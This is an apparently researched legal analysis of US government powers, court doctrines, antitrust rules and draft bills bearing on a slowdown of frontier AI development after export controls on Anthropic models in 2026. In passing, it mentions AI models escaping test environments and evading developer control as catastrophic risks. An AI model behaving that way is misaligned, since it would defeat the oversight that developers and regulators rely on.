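At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

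Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, in which the user asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company also said that other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government may have had evidence it did not share.

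The order rested on export control powers. HSF Kramer connects it with BIS's growing use of "is informed" letters, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the order, which Commerce later withdrew, as a license requirement. Both descriptions are consistent with an "is informed" letter.

It is unclear whether the law allowed this. A foreign customer who uses a model over the internet exchanges text with it but never receives the weights or source code. BIS had advised companies for years that letting a customer use software remotely is generally not an export of the software. The government could reply that a model's answers can contain controlled technical knowledge, or that employees with deeper access could see the code. These arguments are stronger for some answers and some employees than for all use by all foreigners.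 Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. Commerce lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

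OpenAI's case involved no known order. In late June, officials asked the company to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations while the government looked into security concerns. OpenAI agreed, though the request was not legally binding. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order behind the voluntary framework relies on broad discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

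These cases show that the executive branch can delay a release within hours, whatever a court might later decide. But neither measure restricted training, and Anthropic's American researchers could have kept building the next model. The same order might also have less effect next time, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can ask for users' nationality. A company that knows which users are foreign can block them and keep serving Americans.

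### Whether export powers reach domestic training

A company that trains a model in Virginia, keeps the weights there and assigns only American citizens to the project has exported nothing, because nothing crosses a border and no foreign person sees the code. The Export Control Reform Act also covers some activities of Americans that involve no export, but only those related to subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence. The government might argue that a model able to design a biological weapon supports one of those activities, though no court has considered that argument. BIS defines "support" broadly, but the definition depends on what the person knows about the forbidden use, and the developer of a general-purpose model could deny knowing of any.

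BIS could indirectly restrict domestic training by requiring companies to get a license before showing foreign researchers the code for frontier training. The usual deemed-export rules exempt permanent residents, so this would mostly affect people on temporary visas. If they made up 30 percent of a company's researchers and BIS refused every license, research with the same compute would slow to about 82 percent of its former speed by Tadepalli's formula (0.7^0.55 ≈ 0.82). AI agents could replace some of the lost work. Many of the researchers might also take their knowledge to other countries, which would make a US-only slowdown harder to sustain.

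BIS could also ask for audits or research limits in exchange for a license, which a company may need to sell access to its models abroad. The June controls ended after a negotiation of this sort. A company that earns a lot from foreign customers would find this hard to refuse, but one willing to serve only Americans could ignore it. The more a condition concerned domestic research, the easier it would be to argue that BIS was using an export law for a purpose other than controlling exports.

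### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president wide control over foreign economic dealings. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and demand reports and records about them. IEEPA is the legal basis for most US financial sanctions.

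In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this law does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The majority held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The president can still block or prohibit transactions, because the statute expressly grants that power. An order forbidding a company to give a Chinese firm access to a model would therefore still have a clear legal basis. But after this ruling, a president who bases a new economic policy on a general word in an old emergency law risks having the courts strike it down.

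The statute fits domestic training badly because the danger that an American company's model might escape control starts in the United States. The government could point to foreign spies who might steal the weights, and to foreign investors or customers with an interest in the company's property. Courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases, but those cases concerned foreign adversaries and people suspected of helping them. Using a foreign fund's small shareholding as grounds to halt an American company's research would be untested.

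The law also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are information too. The government could reply that Congress left some export-controlled material outside the exemption, so the outcome might depend on whether BIS could lawfully control the model.

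### Clear authorization from Congress

A court may refuse to read a statute as permission for a very large government action, even when the statute's words seem broad enough. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. The DPA included a power to requisition property at the time, but Truman had not used it. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

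The modern version of this limit is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political significance. A halt to frontier training would surely qualify, given how much of the stock market depends on AI. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

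The government's best reply is that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct the economy, and left its terms broad because nobody can predict the next emergency. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy. But in the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts declined to make such an exception for emergency powers over trade. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and three more reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. The government's reply would probably save a reporting duty, which the Act expressly authorizes. It is much weaker for an order to stop training, which the Act does not mention.

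### Code and research as speech

The First Amendment protects the exchange of scientific ideas, and sometimes computer code. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court called the requirement an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected because programmers use it to communicate.

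The government can sometimes regulate code even when it is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A company can argue that training an AI model involves editorial choices, which would make a similar distinction difficult to apply. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that a website's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends when algorithms make the choices. The Court has not decided whether model weights are speech. Weights look more like a machine than a text because people can't read them.

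A limit on chips would be the easiest rule to defend. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may restrict partly expressive conduct if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary. A company under a chip limit could still publish any idea it liked.

The company's best counterargument is that officials must judge a project by its subject, because the cap allows safety research and limits capability research. Courts are very suspicious of rules that treat speech differently based on its topic, as in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The government would answer that it is sorting computing jobs by their effects. A cruder rule that paused all frontier work would avoid this problem.

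Courts would be far more likely to strike down restrictions on publishing or discussing algorithms. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. The government would find it harder to show that publishing a paper on general AI methods would cause a catastrophe.

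### Compelled disclosure

Companies must report many things to the government, including their profits and pollution. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that the state may require advertisers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the duty isn't too burdensome and is reasonably related to the state's interest. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a duty to give a regulator confidential information about investments. Most of the information in a compute log would also be factual, such as the number of hours a chip ran.

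A public report would be more open to challenge. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited *Zauderer* when it ruled against a California law on notices in pregnancy clinics. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of another California law because it made social media companies report their policies on contested subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could object on the same grounds to having to publish its opinion of the risk of catastrophe, or to having to call a project "capability research" when the company sincerely considers it safety research.

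The government could reduce that risk by asking for chip-hours, code and outputs, and letting an auditor choose the labels. Publishing only whether each company complied would also help.

### Warrants and closely regulated industries

Inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors could not search an electrical and plumbing company without one. The Court made exceptions for closely regulated industries. In those industries, *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant if they serve a substantial government interest, need to be frequent or unannounced to do so, and follow a law that clearly limits when inspectors may search and what they may search.

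An AI company's lawyers would cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court counted only four closely regulated industries in its past decisions: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It refused to add hotels. The government could answer that frontier AI poses a clear and significant risk to the public, a factor the Court treated as important. But AI has no long history of close regulation, and a court could reasonably doubt that a few months of voluntary audits had created one.

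This limit still leaves the government room to inspect, because a judge may issue an inspector's warrant without evidence that the particular company broke the law, as long as the site was chosen under a neutral plan. Random selection of chips and data centers would fit that standard well. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection remains a surprise. For records, the government can use a subpoena instead, and courts usually enforce one if the request is relevant and not too broad.

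A permanent inspector inside a company is harder to justify with a series of warrants. The simplest basis would be consent, given in a contract or as a condition of a license, though no current federal law requires a license to train a frontier model.

### Compensation for lost property and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the amounts could be large. A pause that idled 320,000 of a company's 500,000 chips would cost the company about $5.6 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour, not counting lost sales from better models.

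If AI companies sought compensation for restrictions on their chips, the government would have good precedents for refusing it. During the Second World War, it ordered gold mines to close so that workers and equipment could go to more essential mines. The owners asked for compensation, and the Supreme Court refused it in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had restricted the mines without taking them over. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. For most restrictions, courts apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A company would have a weak claim if it could still use its chips to serve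 customers, and a better one if it had to leave them idle for years.

Trade secrets are also property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government could owe compensation for revealing a pesticide maker's data after a law had guaranteed its confidentiality, but owed nothing for data the company submitted knowing officials might release it. A rule on compute disclosure should therefore specify from the start which figures will become public.

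Requiring AI companies to host resident auditors might count as taking their property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court said that ordinary health and safety inspections were different, particularly when they were a condition of a permit. That exception would probably cover government inspectors, but nobody has tested in court whether it would cover private auditors stationed permanently on site.

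A company with a good claim would normally sue for money afterward. A judge would rarely stop a slowdown just because the government might have to pay for it.

### What courts could block quickly

A company can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge may grant within days. It has to show that it is likely to win, that without the order it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. A frontier developer could plausibly claim such harm, since nobody can restore a lead it lost while its rivals kept working.

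Judges would be most likely to block an order that used export or emergency powers to stop purely domestic training, because they would need no secret evidence to see that the order didn't fit the statute. Warrantless entry over a company's objection and a ban on publishing research would also be vulnerable. So would an order that singled out one company for criticizing the administration. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use their power over businesses to punish speech they dislike. Anthropic might have tried such an argument in June, given its public dispute with the Pentagon, but it would have had to show that the security concern was not the real reason.

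Courts would probably defer to the executive on how dangerous a model is, whether foreigners may have access to it, and which exports need a license. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government's view of which contacts would help terrorists, even though the case involved speech. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the law usually used to challenge agency decisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but such cases are hard to win. While the DPA remains in force, courts would probably also uphold a demand for confidential reports under it. An allocation order capping research compute would have the least predictable outcome in court, because the DPA's text is broad and nobody has used it this way.

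An early loss in court could do more damage to a slowdown than to an ordinary regulation. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal judge may generally protect only the parties who sued. If one company won an order suspending a research cap, it could resume research at full speed while its competitors remained bound by the cap, giving each of them a strong reason to sue.

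## Antitrust law and agreements between companies

The government wouldn't need to order a slowdown if the leading companies agreed on one themselves. In early September 2026, five state legislators called on every frontier company to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework and third parties would verify it. Anthropic had already written that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But federal antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and state legislators can't exempt companies from it with a joint statement.

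### Automatic violations and case-by-case judgment

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate Section 1, even if this hurts its customers. If rivals agree to slow down together, a court has to decide how to judge their agreement.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as automatically illegal ("per se"), so companies can't defend them by giving good reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

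The companies would try to persuade a court to use the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court used that rule to judge limits on televised college football, because teams can't hold a championship without agreeing on some rules. AI companies build models without any such agreement, so they would find it hard to make that argument. They would have a better argument for a cap on research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap raises the share of a company's compute that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so its current output would rise. But its better models would still arrive later, which is the purpose of the cap.

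Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never dealt with the companies. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the companies' lawyers couldn't rely on that leniency.

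A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage, and may have to pay its partners' share as well. Suppose four companies have 50 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a year of joint delay made the subscriptions worth 5 percent less. The companies would owe

3 × 50 million × $240 × 0.05 = $1.8 billion.

State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government thinks of the agreement.

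### Public statements and the subscriber lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that coordination began with the employees' letter in July, and that the companies agreed to slow down mainly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. They say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

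In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving people confidence in its safety. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's words as an admission that coordination needs legal protection, and Altman's as a decision to go ahead without it. But Altman may have meant only work that OpenAI can do alone.

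The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they need facts that suggest one, and similar behavior alone isn't enough. The September statements set no date, limit or penalty. In the closest precedent, travelers accused the four largest US airlines of using public talk of "capacity discipline" to keep flights scarce. A judge let that case proceed in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. Those travelers could point to the airlines' handling of their flights as well as their statements, whereas only Anthropic among the AI companies has announced a delay to its next model since September. If its rivals announced matching delays, the subscribers would have a stronger case. By early December there were no reports of a ruling in the subscribers' suit.

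A company can face antitrust enforcement for offering to limit competition, even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war. An AI company that says "We will slow down if you do" is also making an offer, although a regulator might be reluctant to treat a public appeal about catastrophic risk the same way.

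### Sharing safety findings

Companies can usually share safety findings lawfully. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and a report on how a model escaped from a test environment reveals nothing about prices or release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025.

Company lawyers are cautious, and according to Lawfare, fear of enforcement alone can keep companies from cooperating. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese developers (Just Security, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). Rivalry may also explain some of this reluctance, since a company that doesn't want to cooperate can cite antitrust risk as its reason.

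Compute disclosures are more sensitive than test results. A report every two weeks on each company's research share would show its rivals how hard it was working on its next model. Until 2023, federal guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, treated industry surveys as safe if they met conditions that included using data at least three months old and combining data from at least five companies in each figure. Recent figures for named AI companies would have met neither condition. Sending the figures only to an auditor or regulator would avoid most of the risk.

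### A joint delay

The legal risk of a joint delay depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure. The risk is greater if each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests their models and tells them when to stop. A court could still find that the companies had an agreement with each other, because one company's failed test would halt another company's work. A signed pact carries the most risk. The terms that would make a pact last, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for quitting, would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

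Companies could face antitrust risk for agreeing to even a short delay that the government wanted. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical in which several companies would like to give officials more than the 30 days of early access in the voluntary framework. None wants to do so alone, because its rivals would release their models first. If they all agreed to wait 90 days, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output.

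### What protection is available

Amodei asked for a waiver, but no official can simply waive the Sherman Act. The Justice Department and the FTC can decide not to sue, though customers or states still could. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. None of these routes provides everything a lasting agreement to slow down would need.

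| Route | Whose approval | Protection from private suits | Covers a joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | Justice Department | No | Only if the department agrees |
| Section 708 agreement | Sponsoring agency and attorney general | Yes, as a defense | Possibly; untested |
| Petitioning the government | Nobody's | Yes | No |
| Proposed exemption | Nobody's, but notice required | Yes, as a defense | Yes |

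A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The department can change its position later. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security notes that both often take months, which is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks. The agencies can be faster, as in 2020, when they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days.

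Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies when conditions may directly threaten national defense. Officials must announce the meetings, chair them and keep a transcript. The attorney general must consult the head of the FTC and then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. A company can defend itself against federal and state antitrust claims by proving that it followed the agreement. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

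The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. It held a public meeting in May and had an agreement in August. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be very different, since the section has mainly helped companies supply more. But the section's text refers to helping national defense, not only to production, so it fits a joint slowdown better than the Act's powers over scarce materials do. The section also remains in force if the rest of the Act lapses. The larger obstacles are that it requires a willing president and can't bind a company that refuses to join.

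Competing companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, under a doctrine named after the Supreme Court cases *Noerr* (1961) and *Pennington* (1965). The leading developers could therefore draft a research compute cap together and take it to Congress, but they couldn't agree to obey it before it passed. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants jointly refused new cases until Washington, D.C., raised their pay. The Court held that they could ask for the raise together, but that their boycott was automatically illegal.

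### The proposed exemption

A bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a new antitrust defense. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the "development, training, testing" or release of AI. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, theft by China, AI that people can no longer control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of the other dangers. The bill would thus cover a joint pause in training.

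Before a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. That could be hard for a company that also saved money or kept its lead by waiting, and it might not find out whether it was protected until a trial several years later.

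The bill also has gaps that companies could misuse. It says that sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it doesn't say the same about joint delays. It sets no time limit on a delay and would keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late. Adding a public summary, an expiry date and independent verification would make the bill harder to misuse.

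The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is Chinese development of dangerous AI, so an administration opposed to slowing down could ask the court to end an American pause by arguing that it would help China catch up.

In Just Security, people who advised the bill's sponsors argue for it on the grounds that guidance alone would leave companies open to private suits. Their example is the sharing of information about cyberattacks. The agencies issued reassuring guidance in April 2014, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defense bill.

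### The case against an exemption

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objects that the companies are asking for regulation at the same time as an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion, but the attorney general would have to consult him about any Section 708 agreement. The administration has since called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

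Past cases partly support the critics. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipe out of the association's code. AI companies could likewise write a safety rule that their own models passed and a cheaper rival's didn't, or use safety meetings to learn one another's release dates.

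Most antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested review letters, and one added that the agencies would need to answer promptly. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, and at least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber is a business group and quoted the experts anonymously, so the survey is useful for its arguments but doesn't show what the whole profession thinks. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines.

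*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes structured safety talks instead. Under government supervision, for example, an official could set the agenda, keep a record and stop any discussion of prices or customers. Smaller developers could attend, so that the largest companies didn't write rules only for themselves.

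Government supervision makes collusion harder, but it doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their plan to support gasoline prices. The Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress hadn't authorized the plan. AI companies that agreed to halve their research at the White House's informal urging could also lack immunity. Holding the talks under Section 708 would provide supervision and give the companies a legal defense.

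### A legal limit on each company

A binding law would remove most of the antitrust problem. A company that obeys an order hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals, even if they all receive the same order. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a city's rent ceilings weren't illegal price-fixing, because the city had imposed them on landlords. Felstead applies the same reasoning to a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds.

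The law would have to set the limit or have an agency set it. If a state such as California let companies choose a common cap, their choice could count as an agreement. Congress can make exceptions to its antitrust laws, but courts might reject a law letting the largest companies write binding rules for their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for the rest.

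Companies would still need antitrust protection if they wanted to agree to go further than the law required. Under a 15 percent cap on research compute, for example, an agreement to stop at 10 percent would carry the same legal risk as it does today. Ferguson's complaint that regulation can protect the leading companies would also still apply to a mandate. If every company may use the same share of its chips for research, the one with the most chips keeps its advantage. Congress could exempt small developers from the cap and keep antitrust law fully in force for prices, hiring and the sale of models that the cap allows.

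## What Congress would have to enact and who would support it

Congress could settle most of the legal doubts about a slowdown by passing a law that sets the limit and names the officials who enforce it. It had not passed such a law by early December 2026, and the clearest attempt to draft one came from California.

### Why executive orders and accords don't last

President Biden's AI order, signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months. A later president could revoke the 2026 order on early access to models just as easily. The White House accord is weaker still, because the companies that signed it can stop complying without breaking any law.

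Repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses and usually the president's signature, and 41 senators can normally block it. This durability also affects how companies respond, because they have a reason to keep stockpiling research chips if they think a cap will disappear within a year or two.

A president can still refuse to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times. A slowdown would therefore last longer if the law also let someone outside the White House's control, such as a state attorney general, sue violators.

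### What the law has to settle

| Part of the law | What Congress has to decide | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which companies and models the limit applies to | Companies reorganize to escape it |
| Limit | A number, or a method for setting one | Courts may find that Congress never authorized the limit |
| Inspection | Who may see chips, job logs and staff, and from what date | Companies vouch for themselves |
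| Stopping a run | Which official may halt training, and on what evidence | The government has to persuade a judge first |
| Penalties | Fines that exceed the gain from cheating, and liability for executives | Companies treat fines as a business cost |
| Appeal | Which court hears challenges, and whether the limit applies in the meantime | One company wins a suspension while its rivals stay bound |
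| Funding | Money that doesn't depend on each year's budget | The agency can't hire inspectors |
| Change and expiry | Who may tighten or loosen the limit, and when it ends | The limit becomes outdated or lapses by accident |

It is hard to define which companies the law should cover. A revenue test would miss a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. A test based on the size of a training run would cover more small companies each year as chips get cheaper. Research spending is a better guide to which companies are near the frontier, although they may disagree with the government about what counts as research.

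Congress could copy the TikTok law's process for appeals, which sent every challenge to a single appeals court in Washington and set a filing deadline. It could also keep the limit in force for everyone until that court ruled. A wrongly restricted company would then lose some time, but no company could resume research while its rivals waited.

A fixed end date for the limits would force Congress to reconsider them if they had become unnecessary, but it would also let opponents end the slowdown by blocking a renewal, as the lapses of the Defense Production Act show. Congress could instead keep the limits in place until an agency found, after a public review, that they were no longer needed. The agency would also need explicit power to tighten them, because companies add chips every year.

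### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay gives an "early outline" of what he wants Congress to enact. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

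According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, companies would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, not only before selling it. The government or licensed testers would examine it for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. An agency could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh calls this close to a license to train and considers it the essay's most far-reaching idea.

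The plan is much stricter than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes and asked for government power to block or reverse their release. He wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, but that lawmakers shouldn't act too early. Five months later he was also asking for government control over training.

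In September Amodei suggested pacing frontier AI development either by limiting research compute or by blocking models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. That is an advantage over a compute cap, but the law would depend on tests that don't yet work reliably, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed. A government agency would have to make such judgments about every company, probably over the objections of the company's lawyers.

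OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. Parekh reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But they didn't specify a government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so Congress can't assume that OpenAI's support for slowing down extends to Amodei's legislation.

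### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists four other members who joined them, two from each party. The draft would create much of the machinery a slowdown needs, but it would not impose one.

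The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes these main provisions:

- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which covers models they use internally as well as those they sell.
- Each must hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, who checks compliance and also judges whether the framework itself reduces catastrophic risk enough.
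- Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.
- CAISI becomes a permanent body, with an authorized budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, power to charge fees, and permission to pay experts more than the normal federal scale.

Letting auditors judge the framework improves on the White House accord, under which each company writes the controls that its auditor checks. The proposed budget exceeds the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommended for CAISI, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The whistleblower section would protect any employee or contractor who reported a violation of federal AI law. If Congress later enacted a research cap, the section would already cover an engineer who reported mislabeled jobs.

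The penalties are too small to deter companies from breaking a rule that is expensive to follow. The maximum fine is $1 million a day, less than it costs to run 30,000 hidden chips. State attorneys general could seek court orders, which would help if a president declined to enforce the law. But the draft would not limit research or let an agency halt a training run.

In July the same two representatives narrowed the draft into *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill treats a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter, says the bill uses research spending to determine which companies it covers, so that the rules apply to only a handful. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers would still decide whether to release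 a model that poses a serious threat.

Senate negotiators considered a draft bill that would have gone further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care, letting the government block unsafe models, and overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

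On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) attributes this account to Warner's office. One objection is little evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted, but it means that supporters would need Senate floor time, which party leaders control.

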